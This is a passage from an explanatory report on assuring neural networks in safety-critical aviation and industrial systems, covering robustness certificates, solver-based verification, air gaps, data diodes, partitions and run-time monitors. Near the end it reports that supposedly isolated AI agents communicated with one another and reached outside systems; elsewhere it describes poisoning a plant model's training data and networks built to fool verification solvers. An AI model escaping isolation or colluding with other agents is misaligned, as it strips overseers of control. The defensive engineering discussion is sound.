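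The consortium found that engineers can mostly verify robustness only locally, for instance by showing that slight changes to one particular picture will not change the network's answer. Doing this for 10,000 pictures is worthwhile, but it leaves the rest of the input space unverified. Some networks with few inputs allow wider guarantees.

### Statistical certificates

Levy and Perl propose certifying neural networks with statistical tests of robustness. An authority would set an acceptable failure probability and the range of disturbances to cover, such as glare or scratches on a lens. The developer would then take an image that the network classifies correctly, create many randomly disturbed copies, and record the network's highest confidence in any wrong answer for each copy. If these values follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve, or can be transformed to fit one, the curve gives the probability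 of an error. The developer would repeat this for many images, average the results, and add a margin from Hoeffding's inequality.

Requiring the authority to choose the number publicly before anyone tests is a good idea. On small collision-avoidance networks, the method's estimates came within 1% of exact calculations and took under 16 minutes instead of hours. The method could be useful for comparing models or finding weak spots.

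However, Levy and Perl apply it on paper to an emergency braking system with a target of one failure in a billion hours, where it seems unworkable. They say that developers can calculate the sample size in advance, but they do not give the number. For 99% confidence and a margin of one in a billion, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 2.3 billion billion images, which would take some 73,000 years to test at a million images a second. The inequality requires far more samples than necessary when failures are rare, and a simple count of failure-free tests would need only 4.6 billion independent samples.

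Accuracy to within 1% is also weak evidence about events with a probability of one in a billion. A curve may fit thousands of ordinary values and still be badly wrong in its far tail, where these rare events lie. Levy and Perl acknowledge that random sampling could miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness. Their method starts from correctly classified images, so the result leaves out pedestrians whom the network misses without any disturbance. The proposal also compares a probability per image with a limit per hour, without a conversion like Pai's.

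Engineers don't need to sample a system's possible inputs if there are few enough to check them all. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) applies this to collision avoidance by dividing the operational design domain into a finite grid. A compact network gives the right answer for at least 97% of the grid points, and a small lookup table corrects the rest, so together they are right at every point.

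## Proving properties of small networks

Checking every point of a grid misses the inputs between the points, unless the system rounds its inputs to the grid. Formal verification covers those inputs too. Engineers state a property that should hold for every input in a region, and a program called a solver searches for either a proof or a counterexample, an input in the region for which the property fails. Engineers have long verified some ordinary source code this way. The method is especially attractive for networks because a proof doesn't depend on anyone understanding the weights or thinking of the right test. Agogino and colleagues include formal methods in the evidence they recommend for certification.

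### Ranges and cases

The two-unit network max(0, x − y) + max(0, y − x) computes the vertical distance between two aircraft at heights x and y, measured in thousands of feet. If both heights are between 0 and 1, the aircraft can't be more than 1,000 feet apart vertically, so the output should never exceed 1.

The quickest way to check this is to work out the range of each quantity in turn. If x and y both lie between 0 and 1, then x − y lies between −1 and 1, so unit 1 outputs something between 0 and 1. The same holds for unit 2, so the sum lies between 0 and 2. This interval bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, because it includes the case where both units output 1. That case is impossible, since each aircraft would have to be 1,000 feet above the other.

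A solver can get the exact answer by considering separately whether each unit is on (its total is positive) or off:

| Unit 1 | Unit 2 | When this happens | Output | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Off | x is greater than y | x − y | 1 |
| Off | On | y is greater than x | y − x | 1 |
| Off | Off | x equals y | 0 | 0 |
| On | On | Never | – | – |

The true maximum is therefore 1. Within each case the network only adds and multiplies by constants, which solvers handle quickly. But every extra unit can double the number of cases, so 300 units could give 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that checking even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, so no known method for it is always fast.

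### How solvers avoid most of the cases

Interval bounds are loose here because the calculation drops the link between the two units, which both depend on x − y. A linear relaxation keeps that link. It replaces each unit's bent response with straight lines that enclose it. If a unit's total z lies between −1 and 1, its output never rises above the line (z + 1)/2. For the two units, this gives

unit 1 ≤ (x − y + 1)/2 and unit 2 ≤ (y − x + 1)/2.

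When the solver adds these together, x and y cancel and the sum is at most 1, which proves the property without splitting into cases.

The lines are less accurate in the middle of the range. At z = 0 the line gives ½, although the unit outputs 0. If the engineers also want to prove that the network gives 0 whenever the aircraft are level, the lines aren't enough, because with x = y they only limit the output to at most 1. The solver therefore splits the problem according to whether x − y is negative. If it isn't, unit 1 outputs x − y and unit 2 outputs 0, so the total is x − y, which is 0 for level aircraft. The other half works the same way. Because one split determines what both units output, the solver considers two cases instead of four.

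This method is called branch and bound. The solver calculates bounds for the whole region and, if they don't prove the property, splits the region and tries again on each part. It can split on a unit, as here, or on an input, for example by treating heights above and below 500 feet separately. When the bounds prove the property for one part, the solver doesn't need to split that part further. Solvers usually search for counterexamples as well. They stop when they find one, when nothing is left to prove, or when they run out of time.

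A counterexample can expose a fault that tests have missed. The faulty network with weights of −0.65 and 0.8 in unit 2 passed two tests that together activated both units. A solver checking that the output is always 0 for two aircraft at the same height would find that heights of 1 and 1 give 0.15, or 150 feet.

### ACAS Xu and its 45 networks

Much of this research has used ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. It gives one of five advisories: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Its designers calculated the expected cost of each advisory in advance and stored the results in lookup tables. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) describes five tables, one for each previous advisory. Each covers nearly 90 million combinations of distance, angles, speeds and time until the aircraft lose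 vertical separation.

The tables need over 2 gigabytes of memory, which is a lot for certified avionics. Researchers therefore trained a network to approximate them, then replaced it with 45 smaller, faster networks, one for each combination of the five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until loss of vertical separation. Together they take up less than 3 megabytes.

The networks lost some of the tables' accuracy. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) reports that a network version performed as well as the original table in simulation. But when Boniol and colleagues compared five of the 45 networks with the tables entry by entry, the networks agreed 92% to 99% of the time where the tables gave "clear of conflict" and only 57% to 70% of the time where the tables called for a turn. Some of these mismatches may be mild, such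 as a weak turn in place of a strong one, but they are concentrated in the situations where the advice matters most.

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties of the networks with their solver, Reluplex. It treats the weights as linear equations and lets units break the max(0, z) rule while it searches for a solution. It then repairs those units, and splits on a unit only after repairing it five times. Splitting on about a tenth of the units was often enough to settle all the others. The table gives seven of the ten properties. Reluplex proved the other three, each on a single network.

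| Property | Result in 2017 |
|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the cost score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | Proved for 41 networks, out of time on 4 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scoring advisory | Proved for 1 network, counterexamples for 35 |
| If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the network never gives "clear of conflict" (two versions) | Both proved for 42 networks |
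| If the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the network advises a strong right turn | Proved for 1 network |
| With a large vertical separation, the network never advises a strong turn | Out of time on 1 network |
| With a large vertical separation and a previous "weak left", the network gives "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | Counterexample for 1 network |

The 35 counterexamples came from a problem with the property. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, and the researchers decided this was acceptable even when the other aircraft was far away. The counterexample in the last row was a real fault, in which the network disagreed with the lookup table. Simulations had already shown this, and the researchers planned to retrain the network.

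Reluplex took an average of more than two and a half hours per network to prove the first property. Modern solvers need seconds for most of these problems. In 2026, three of them solved all 186 problems in the standard ACAS Xu set, proving the property in 139 and finding a counterexample in 47.

A designer may also be able to avoid using a network. Boniol and colleagues store the advisories in decision diagrams, where a series of yes-or-no questions leads to an answer and identical branches are stored only once. The diagrams take much less memory than the tables and give the same advice at every table entry.

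### The 2026 competition

Researchers compare neural network solvers in an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. It found 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples, using linear relaxation with branch and bound on graphics processors. Vibecheck, which its developers created in two months with an AI coding agent, came second with 3,108 problems solved.

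| Problem set | Weights per network | Problems | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 100% |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 62 | 100% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 61.5% |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.7 million | 45 | 80% |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 80% |
| VGG16 (larger photographs) | 138 million | 18 | 100% |

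The number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a problem is. VGG16 is by far the largest network in the table, but in some of its problems only one pixel can change. In the transformer problems every pixel can change, and the networks contain more kinds of curves for the solver to enclose. Some of the sets also leave out easy problems, so the percentages don't apply to typical images. A problem counts as solved if the solver finds a counterexample, as it did in all 36 of the solved traffic-sign problems.

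Solvers can also be wrong. ACT, which came tenth in the main track, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, while no other solver reported more than 123. Under the competition's rules, a claimed proof is accepted unless another tool produces a valid counterexample, and the proposers had already removed most of the images with known counterexamples. ACT may be right, but the competition provides little evidence that it is. Even α,β-CROWN gave one wrong answer, on a set with deliberately hidden counterexamples. The organisers hope to eventually require proofs that a separate program can check, which would matter a great deal to a certification authority.

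All of these networks are far smaller than a modern large language model. One response is to verify a small network that takes a larger one's output as its input. In the safeNLP competition set, a language model converts each sentence into 30 numbers, and a network with only about 4,000 weights classifies the result. One version has to recognise when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine. The researchers rewrote each such question in many ways and drew a box around the resulting points. The solver then had to prove that the small network classified every point in the box correctly.

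The two leading solvers settled all 1,080 of these problems, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples. A counterexample may not correspond to any real sentence, since the box includes points that no sentence produces. A new wording may also fall outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply. The small network could still be useful as a filter, but nobody has proved anything about the language model that supplies its inputs.

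### Properties that nobody can write down

A property must be stated mathematically before a solver can check it. This is easy for ACAS Xu, whose inputs are distances, angles and speeds. It is also possible for the networks that Collins Aerospace contributed to the competition, which estimate the remaining life of aircraft parts. Some of their properties require the estimate to stay within a given range when the sensor readings are within specified ranges.

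The property "if there is an aircraft in this image, the network finds it" cannot be stated precisely enough to prove, because nobody can specify in pixels what counts as an aircraft.

Some researchers get around this by putting an image generator in front of the network. In one set of competition problems, a generator produces a camera image from an aircraft's position and heading on a taxiway, plus two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. A second network steers the aircraft from that image. The combined network has just four inputs, so solvers can check the steering for whole ranges of position and heading. Nine solvers settled all 60 problems, with 59 proofs and one counterexample. But the proofs cover only images that the generator can produce, which may not include wet taxiways, for example. Engineers still have to show that the generated images represent the real ones.

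### Rounded arithmetic

Most proofs treat a network's calculations as exact, but the aircraft's computer rounds the results, so the network's output can vary slightly with the order of the calculations.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that detect the order or precision of the computer's calculations and change their behaviour in response. These networks misled every solver the researchers tested. Even a solver that allows for its own rounding errors can be misled, because it bounds the network's exact output, while the deployed network produces a rounded one.

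These networks were designed to deceive, and an honest developer is unlikely to produce one by accident. The developer can also prove a slightly stricter property than necessary, to allow for ordinary rounding. But that isn't enough for a buyer who doesn't trust the supplier. Researchers are trying to solve this with proofs about rounded arithmetic itself, the subject of *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026). Such proofs are harder, especially when the order of calculation can vary, so it helps if engineers fix that order on the aircraft's computer.

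### Robustness and correctness

For image networks, researchers mostly prove local robustness, meaning that the network's answer for one image stays the same if no pixel changes by more than a small amount, δ. Katz and colleagues tested the same property on ACAS Xu, whose inputs are measurements instead of pixels. At one of their five test points, Reluplex found a counterexample with δ = 0.05 and proved that there was none with δ = 0.025.

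A robust answer can still be wrong. If a network misses an aircraft in a picture, a proof of local robustness shows that it will also miss the aircraft in every slightly altered copy. The two vision transformers in the competition classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. A proof about one picture also does not cover a second photograph taken a moment later, in which many pixels may have changed by more than δ.

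Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but the networks may become less accurate. Ladner and colleagues report results for two networks of the same design, trained on small photographs of ten kinds of object. The first was trained to tolerate changes of 2 brightness levels out of 255. It classified 84% of test images correctly, and the solver could prove that 66% would stay correct under any such change. The second was trained to tolerate changes of 8 levels. It classified 57% correctly, and the solver could prove that 35% would stay correct under any such change. An aircraft maker would have to decide whether protection against larger changes is worth so many more mistakes on ordinary images.

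### Proving that the aircraft don't collide

Proofs about the ACAS Xu networks have a similar weakness. A proof may show that a network always advises a turn when another aircraft is directly ahead, but the turn could still come too late, or the network could reverse its advice a second later. To rule out a collision, engineers must analyse the whole control loop, including how the aircraft moves and what the networks advise next.

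In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) worked backwards from every situation in which the two aircraft were less than 500 feet apart horizontally with no vertical separation. For each one, they calculated where the aircraft could have been a second earlier, ran the networks to see which of those positions would have produced the advice needed to reach that situation, and repeated the process. If the chain reached a point where the aircraft were still more than 60,760 feet apart, the system had allowed a collision from a normal starting position. To keep the number of network inputs finite, they rounded positions, headings and speeds to a grid.

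The researchers made generous assumptions. The sensors were perfect, the drone followed the advice instantly, and the other aircraft flew in a straight line at constant speed. They still found collisions, and by refining the grid they found some in the original system, without the rounding. With tighter limits on the drone's speed, they proved the rounded version safe under the same assumptions.

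This approach only needs to run the networks, so it works for networks of any size or design. Like other grid methods, however, it is impractical for raw camera images. The proof also holds only while the aircraft behave as the model assumes, so it no longer applies if the other aircraft turns.

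## Air gaps and one-way links

Tests and proofs apply only to the version of a system that engineers checked. If an intruder replaces a neural network's weights, a proof about the old ones no longer applies. Operators of safety-critical equipment therefore restrict its connections to other computers. They do this at power stations, chemical works and waterworks, where equipment that can kill people shares a site with office computers that need data from it.

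### The Purdue model

Operational technology means computers that monitor or control physical equipment. Engineers commonly use the Purdue model to describe how these computers are connected. The model sorts a company's computers into levels, from the sensors on the machinery up to the office network.

Suppose a chemical plant pumps cooling water around a reaction vessel that could burst if the water stopped. A sensor at Level 0 measures the temperature of the pump's bearings. At Level 1, a controller (a small, rugged computer) reads the sensor and starts a spare pump if a bearing overheats. Operators watch the process on a control-room screen at Level 2. At Level 3, a database called a historian stores readings from the whole site. Staff on the business networks, Levels 4 and 5, use some of those readings to plan maintenance and order parts.

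Intruders often start on the business networks because staff use them to read email and browse the web. Barriers between the network levels are meant to stop intruders from reaching the controller.

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) matches the levels with established and potential uses of AI. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote this voluntary guidance with eight other agencies from the United States and six other countries.

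| Purdue level | Equipment | Example uses of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, and devices such as valve motors | Source of data for training models and spotting deviations |
| 1 | Local controllers | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or help maintain a safe state |
| 2 | Control-room screens and supervision of one process | Detecting early signs of equipment trouble and alerting operators |
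| 3 | Site-wide systems, including historians | Predicting maintenance needs, making recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and agents for business processes, analysis of plant and office data |

The agencies say companies typically use predictive models at Levels 0 to 3 and language models at Levels 4 and 5, where the language models may work on data exported from the plant.

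### Air gaps, data diodes and removable media

The strictest barrier is an air gap. In the chemical plant, engineers could wire the sensor to the controller and connect the controller to nothing else. Nobody outside could reach it over a network, but the maintenance planners would have to walk to the pump to get a reading. An air gap also has to exclude connections that people forget, such as a wireless adapter, or a modem that a supplier installed years ago for remote repairs.

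A one-way link lets readings out without letting anything in. The usual device, a data diode, has a transmitter on the protected side and a receiver on the other, often joined by an optical fibre. The receiving side has no transmitter, so an intruder who controlled every computer there still couldn't send a command back through the link.

Data diodes make communication less reliable. Computers normally confirm each message they receive, and the sender repeats any that went missing. No confirmation can come back over a data diode, so the sender has to send extra copies in advance. If one message in 1,000 goes missing at random, sending everything twice reduces the loss to about one in a million.

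A firewall also restricts traffic, but it uses software to check each message against a set of rules. It can let in replies to requests from inside the plant, which is convenient, but a mistake in the rules or the software may let in other traffic too.

An outward one-way link protects equipment from interference, but it doesn't keep the exported data secret. CISA and its partners warn that documents such as network diagrams stay valuable to attackers for a long time, and that a central store of plant data could help someone design a more precise attack.

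Software updates still have to reach equipment behind an air gap or an outward link, and someone usually carries them in on a USB drive or a laptop. In a controlled transfer, an engineer scans the drive on a separate computer and checks the file's digital signature to confirm that the file came from the supplier and that nobody has altered it. The engineer then records who is loading which version and tests the equipment before anyone relies on it.

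### The US nuclear rules

US nuclear power stations work under some of the strictest rules of this kind. *Protection of digital computer and communication systems and networks*, a binding section of the Code of Federal Regulations, requires operators to protect systems associated with safety, physical security and emergency preparedness, as well as any support equipment whose compromise would harm those functions. It does not mention air gaps or one-way links. Instead, every operator must have a cybersecurity plan approved by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Operators typically develop these plans from published guidance, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General (2026).

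The barriers appear in the NRC's *Cyber Security Programs for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2022), a draft of the guide that the agency issued the following year. The draft divides a plant's digital systems into five levels, numbered in the opposite order to the Purdue levels, so Level 4 is the most protected part of the plant rather than an office network.

Level 4 contains the systems that perform safety and security functions, such as shutting down the reactor or detecting intruders on the site, and the equipment those systems depend on. If a system has several functions, the most important one determines its level. Data may flow from Level 4 to Level 3 and from Level 3 to Level 2, but not back. The NRC prefers hardware to enforce this one-way flow. Firewalls or similar devices monitor and restrict traffic at the other boundaries.

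The draft allows exceptions in which a device at a lower level starts communicating with one at a higher level. Each exception should have a full justification and a risk analysis. A data diode would physically rule out these exceptions.

Operators can also isolate a device from all other digital devices. An analogue signal, such as a voltage that represents a temperature, can still carry a reading out of an isolated device, but it can't carry a program in. For updates to equipment behind a data diode, the draft accepts a combination of measures to ensure that the update contains no known malware and nobody has tampered with it on the way.

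These details are one acceptable way of meeting the rule, and operators may propose others. The NRC has also written an alternative rule, which suits new reactor designs. Operators who use it analyse what harm a cyberattack could do and choose their protections accordingly. *Establishing Risk-Informed and Technology-Inclusive Cybersecurity Programs for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026), the NRC's draft guide to that rule, covers network designs that support AI or remote operation. The operator must confirm that such a design is secure enough with two analyses, one of how an attacker could compromise the plant's functions in sequence and one of the individual systems.

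The NRC is also considering relaxing a real air gap. Operators may currently store certain sensitive security documents only on standalone computers. *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) proposes letting staff view them from networked computers if the system holding the documents has suitable security controls. The NRC considers standalone computers a significant burden, particularly for companies designing new reactors. Comments closed in July, and the agency does not appear to have issued a final rule by early December.

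### What separation adds to a safety argument

Separation supports a claim that outsiders have few ways to interfere with a system. The NRC's 2026 draft guide lists five pathways for an attack:

- physical access
- wired connections
- wireless connections
- the supply chain
- portable media and mobile devices

An air-gapped system has no wired or wireless connection to other networks. Engineers can check this largely by looking for cables and radios, which is much easier than showing that a complicated program has no security holes.

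Separation also helps keep the installed system identical to the one engineers tested. If a supplier can't send updates over a network, the program changes only when someone visits the equipment to change it, and the plant can record each visit. However, the equipment may run for months with a known fault before someone installs the correction.

Barriers also limit what a faulty component can reach. Suppose a model on the office network predicts which pump bearings will fail. If the only link between the plant and the office is a data diode that lets data out of the plant but not in, the model can't stop a pump, however bad its predictions are. But a planner who trusts it may postpone the repair of a pump that is about to break, so the hazard analysis still has to cover how its advice affects people. Partitioning similarly limits what a faulty program can reach when several programs share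 one computer.

An air gap provides no evidence that a system's outputs are correct. A model that misclassifies a failing bearing as healthy will still do so without a network connection.

### Stuxnet

The best-known attack across an air gap is Stuxnet, a computer worm that researchers discovered in 2010. It damaged centrifuges at Natanz, an Iranian uranium enrichment plant whose control computers had no internet connection. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Cybersecurity for Nuclear Power Plants* attributes the worm's spread to portable media. How it first got into the plant is still disputed, but contractors who worked there may well have carried it in, knowingly or not.

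Stuxnet infected the computers that engineers used to program the plant's controllers and added its own instructions to the controllers' code. These instructions changed the speed of the centrifuges while operators saw normal readings. Stuxnet also hid the added instructions from anyone viewing the controller's program on an infected computer, so an engineer could have reviewed every line on the screen and found nothing wrong.

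The usual checks on incoming files would also have had trouble detecting Stuxnet. A scan for known malware could not have recognised it when it was new, and some of its files carried valid digital signatures that the attackers had made with stolen keys.

According to the Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents the US industry, plants authorise portable devices only for specific tasks, limit their movement from less secure to more secure equipment, and scan for viruses. They also give extra screening and training to people who work on digital equipment. The institute concludes that plants are well protected from attacks like Stuxnet. The limits on devices and people probably help most, since they reduce the number of times anything crosses the air gap, whatever the malware looks like. The virus scans would do little against a new attack by a government.

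### Running a learned model behind a barrier

A frozen model on local hardware needs no outside connection, so an air gap suits it well. The gap also makes the weights harder to change.

A hosted language model runs on its provider's computers, so requests must go out to the provider and answers must come back. An air gap blocks both. An outward data diode would let requests out but block the answers. To use a language model behind either barrier, a plant must obtain the weights and run the model on its own machines.

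A plant could also lose its air gap by replacing a controller. CISA and its partners report that some industrial devices now come with built-in AI that may need the internet to work. They advise buyers to ask whether a product can run on the premises without continuous access to the supplier's network, and to insist on being able to turn the AI features off.

### Monitoring drift

A model can become less accurate even if its weights stay the same, because the plant around it changes, which is called drift. Suppose the chemical plant replaces its pumps with a type whose bearings normally run hotter. A model that learned from the old pumps may classify healthy bearings as failing, and operators may start to ignore its warnings.

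To detect drift, engineers compare the model's predictions with what happened afterwards. One plant may have too few failures for this to work quickly. Suppose a plant has 50 pumps and each fails about once in five years, so about ten fail each year. If the share of failures the model predicts drops from 90% to 70%, the expected number it misses rises from one a year to three. But a model that still predicted 90% would miss three or more in about 7% of years by chance, so one such year is weak evidence of drift.

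In the pooled records of ten similar plants, the expected number of misses would rise from 10 a year to 30, an increase that chance alone would be very unlikely to produce. Developers therefore have good reason to want data from every site. An outward one-way link can supply it continuously. With a full air gap, someone has to copy the logs and carry them out, so developers learn about problems later.

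By design, a one-way link also prevents the developers from correcting the model remotely, so the plant needs someone on site who can switch the model off and return to ordinary automation. CISA and its partners recommend deciding in advance how far the model's performance may fall before it is switched off.

### Retraining and poisoned data

To correct the drift, developers retrain the model on newer data, usually outside the protected network, where they have more powerful computers. The plant exports its readings, the developers produce new weights, and an engineer carries the file in as an update after the responsible people have approved it.

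The engineer can check the file's signature and scan it for malware, but neither check reveals whether the training data were sound. Suppose an attacker breaks into the office network, where the plant keeps its exported readings, and edits out the warning signs that preceded past bearing failures. The developers unknowingly train a model on the altered records and sign it. The engineer then follows the approved procedure and installs a model that has learned to ignore overheating bearings.

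This is data poisoning, and it lets an attacker on the office network influence the protected equipment even though the link is one-way. The plant can make it harder by keeping an original copy of the readings on the protected side and comparing it with the copy used for training. Engineers can also test each new model on readings that never left the site. These tests would probably catch the crude attack described above, but they might miss one that affects the model only in rare circumstances that the attacker has chosen.

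CISA and its partners mention the risk of poisoning but also recommend continuously updating models with new plant data. Continuous updating may be reasonable for a model that only schedules maintenance, but it is a poor fit for safety-critical equipment, because each new version has to cross the barrier and the evidence gathered for the old version may not apply to it.

### The direction of data and the use of language models

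The agencies prefer push-based architectures, in which the plant sends data out to the AI system and the AI system has no lasting access to the plant's network. Where data must go to a business network, they recommend one-way transfers, with an intermediate storage area that auditors can check. Their example is a model that predicts when equipment will need maintenance. It can read the plant's data but can't change anything, and engineers log its inputs and outputs and look for unusual predictions.

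They are more cautious about AI that controls equipment directly, because a problem can grow before operators notice it. They advise limiting such control unless a person is involved in the decisions, and keeping a way to switch back to conventional automation or manual operation.

The agencies write that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used" to make safety decisions. Their reasons are that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions by itself and that it can produce plausible but false information. Language models have improved since the agencies wrote this in December 2025, but better average performance would not justify overturning the advice. A company that wanted a language model to decide when to shut down a chemical process would still have to show that dangerous errors were rare enough for that function.

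The Diablo Canyon nuclear power station in California shows how an operator can use generative AI without letting it make such decisions. The Markup's *For the First Time, Artificial Intelligence Is Being Used* (2025) reports that the plant received eight Nvidia H100 processors at the end of 2024 to run Neutron Enterprise, a tool from the start-up Atomic Canyon that helps workers navigate the plant's technical documents. Latitude Media's *PG&E deploys nation's first generative AI model for nuclear at Diablo Canyon* describes it as essentially a search engine. Atomic Canyon trained the underlying models on 53 million pages of public NRC documents, so the training did not require the plant's own data.

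The companies call this the first on-site use of generative AI at a US nuclear plant. "On-site" means that the processors are at the plant, but they can still have a connection to the outside. The more important protection is that the tool searches documents and does not operate equipment. A worker who relies on the wrong document could still make a dangerous mistake, but can also open the document and check it. Executives at the plant and at Atomic Canyon told Utility Dive that the tool could eventually play a more direct role in building and running nuclear plants. The operator would then need a new hazard analysis, even if the processors stayed where they are.

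The quality of the barrier matters more with AI agents, because they can run programs and use other software. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another and reached outside systems. Engineers who rely on software to isolate an AI system therefore have to verify the isolation, for instance by trying to send data out from inside it.

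## Partitions, monitors and fallback controllers

Avionics engineers have relied on software isolation for decades, because one aircraft computer often runs programs of several assurance levels. A Level D maintenance program may share a processor with Level A flight controls. If engineers can show that the maintenance program can't disturb the flight controls, they need only Level D evidence for it. Otherwise they have to treat everything on the computer as Level A. A learned model that nobody can fully review can also share a computer with flight controls if engineers can show that it can't disturb them.

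### Partitions in memory and time

ARINC 653 is the usual standard for operating systems of this kind. It gives each program a partition, with its own region of memory and its own slots of processor time. Engineers set both in a configuration table before the aircraft flies, and the programs can't change them.

A circuit called the memory management unit enforces the memory limits. It checks every address a program tries to read or write, and blocks any outside the program's region. The operating system can then restart that program's partition while the others keep running.

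The operating system divides processor time by repeating a fixed schedule. In a cycle of 50 milliseconds, the flight controls might get the first 20, a camera network the next 25 and a maintenance log the last 5. After 45 milliseconds, a hardware timer interrupts the network, whether or not it has finished, and the operating system starts the log. A network stuck in an endless loop would therefore waste only its own 25 milliseconds in each cycle.

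The operating system, the processor and the configuration table must all be trustworthy enough for the most critical program on board, which here is Level A. Even then, the partition only stops the network from interfering with other programs. If the flight controls use the network's estimate of where the runway is, a wrong estimate will still reach them on schedule through the approved channel.

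Neural networks also tend to need hardware that is hard to partition. The cores of a multicore processor share caches and a path to memory, so a program on one core can slow down a program on another without touching its data. Graphics processors are even harder to partition. They run thousands of small calculations at once, in an order chosen by a hardware scheduler whose details the manufacturer may not publish. The operating system may be unable to stop a batch of work at a fixed moment, so a late batch can run into the next partition's time. A graphics processor can also access memory without going through the main processor's memory management unit, so engineers need another circuit to check its addresses.

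Cima and colleagues treat this complex hardware as an added risk that developers must evaluate. Developers can reduce the risk by running the network on a separate computer with a narrow, checked connection to the rest of the aircraft. This adds weight and power consumption, but it keeps timing faults in the graphics processor from delaying the flight controls.

### One cycle of run-time assurance

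To deal with wrong outputs, engineers add a run-time monitor and a safe fallback controller. The US military already uses this arrangement with human pilots. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System predicts the aircraft's path over the terrain and warns the pilot of an imminent crash. If the pilot doesn't respond, perhaps after losing consciousness in a hard turn, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) points out that the system contains no machine learning, and that the pilot is the complex component that nobody can verify.

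The same design with a computer instead of a pilot is called the Simplex architecture. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes it as an unverified complex controller alongside a verified backup controller, with a verified monitor and switch to choose between them.

Suppose a network steers a taxiing aircraft using a forward-facing camera, and the aircraft's wheels would leave the pavement if it strayed 10 metres from the centreline. Ten times a second, the following happens:

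1. Ordinary software checks that the readings the monitor will use, such as satellite positions, are valid and recent.
2. The network looks at the latest image and proposes a steering command.
3. The backup controller works out its own command, which in this case is to brake to a stop.
4. The monitor predicts where the aircraft would end up if it followed the network for one more cycle and then braked.
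5. If that path stays on the pavement, the switch passes on the network's command. If it doesn't, the switch disconnects the network and applies the brakes.
6. The system records any intervention, and reconnects the network only after a stated condition holds, so that control doesn't flick back and forth.

The monitor and the brakes do not depend on how the network works, and their code is short enough for people to review in the conventional way.

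### How early the switch must happen

If the monitor waited until the aircraft was 10 metres from the centreline, it would be too late. Suppose the aircraft is moving at 10 metres per second and pointing slightly to one side, so that it drifts sideways at 1 metre per second. The monitor and brakes take half a second to react, and the aircraft then needs 5 seconds to stop, at half its original speed on average. The position may be wrong by 1 metre. The latest safe point to switch is then

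10 − 1 − 1 × (0.5 + 5/2) = 6 metres

from the centreline. At half the speed, the drift and the stopping time both halve, and the aircraft can wait until 8.1 metres. The calculation assumes that the aircraft doesn't turn further away before the brakes act, so a designer who expects violent steering errors has to switch earlier.

A monitor that switches early will also interrupt the network when nothing is wrong. Stopping on a runway is dangerous if another aircraft is about to land, so Collins Aerospace gave its taxiing system an intermediate command, "slow". Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to improve its estimate.

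An aircraft in the air can't stop, so engineers need a more general test. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, simulate the backup manoeuvre from the aircraft's present state x over the next T seconds. Let h be the margin to the nearest limit, such as the height above the lowest permitted altitude, and let h_b be the margin inside a smaller region where the backup controller can keep the aircraft safe indefinitely. The present state is safe if

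min{ lowest h during the manoeuvre, h_b at the end } ≥ 0.

The aircraft must therefore break no limit on the way and finish somewhere it can stay. As this margin shrinks, the system mixes the two commands instead of switching abruptly:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command,

where λ rises from 0, when the pilot has full control, to 1, when the backup does.

The team tested this on a modified F-16 at Edwards Air Force Base, in 14 scenarios over five flights. The limits covered g-forces, maximum and minimum altitude, the edge of a permitted area, and combinations of these. The pilot tried to exceed these limits, and the system enforced every one.

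This is good evidence that the method works on a full-size aircraft, but 14 scenarios are too few to estimate precisely how often the system would fail. A system that failed in 19% of such scenarios would still have a 5% chance of passing all 14. The stronger claim comes from the mathematics, which depends on an accurate model of how the aircraft moves. In these flights the monitor also supervised a human pilot rather than a neural network, but for this kind of limit the difference probably matters little, since the monitor uses only commands and the aircraft's state.

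Sometimes the backup controller is itself too complicated to prove safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace the proof. The backup proposes a sequence of commands that ends in a safe state, and the monitor checks the sequence before accepting it. If a later proposal fails the check, the system follows the last sequence that passed. In one of the paper's case studies, neural networks prevented collisions in groups of F-16s even though the networks occasionally gave unsafe commands.

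### Multiplying the error rates

The appeal of a monitor is easiest to see in numbers. If a network makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 flight hours and the monitor misses one such error in 10,000, the rate of uncaught errors is

10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷ per flight hour,

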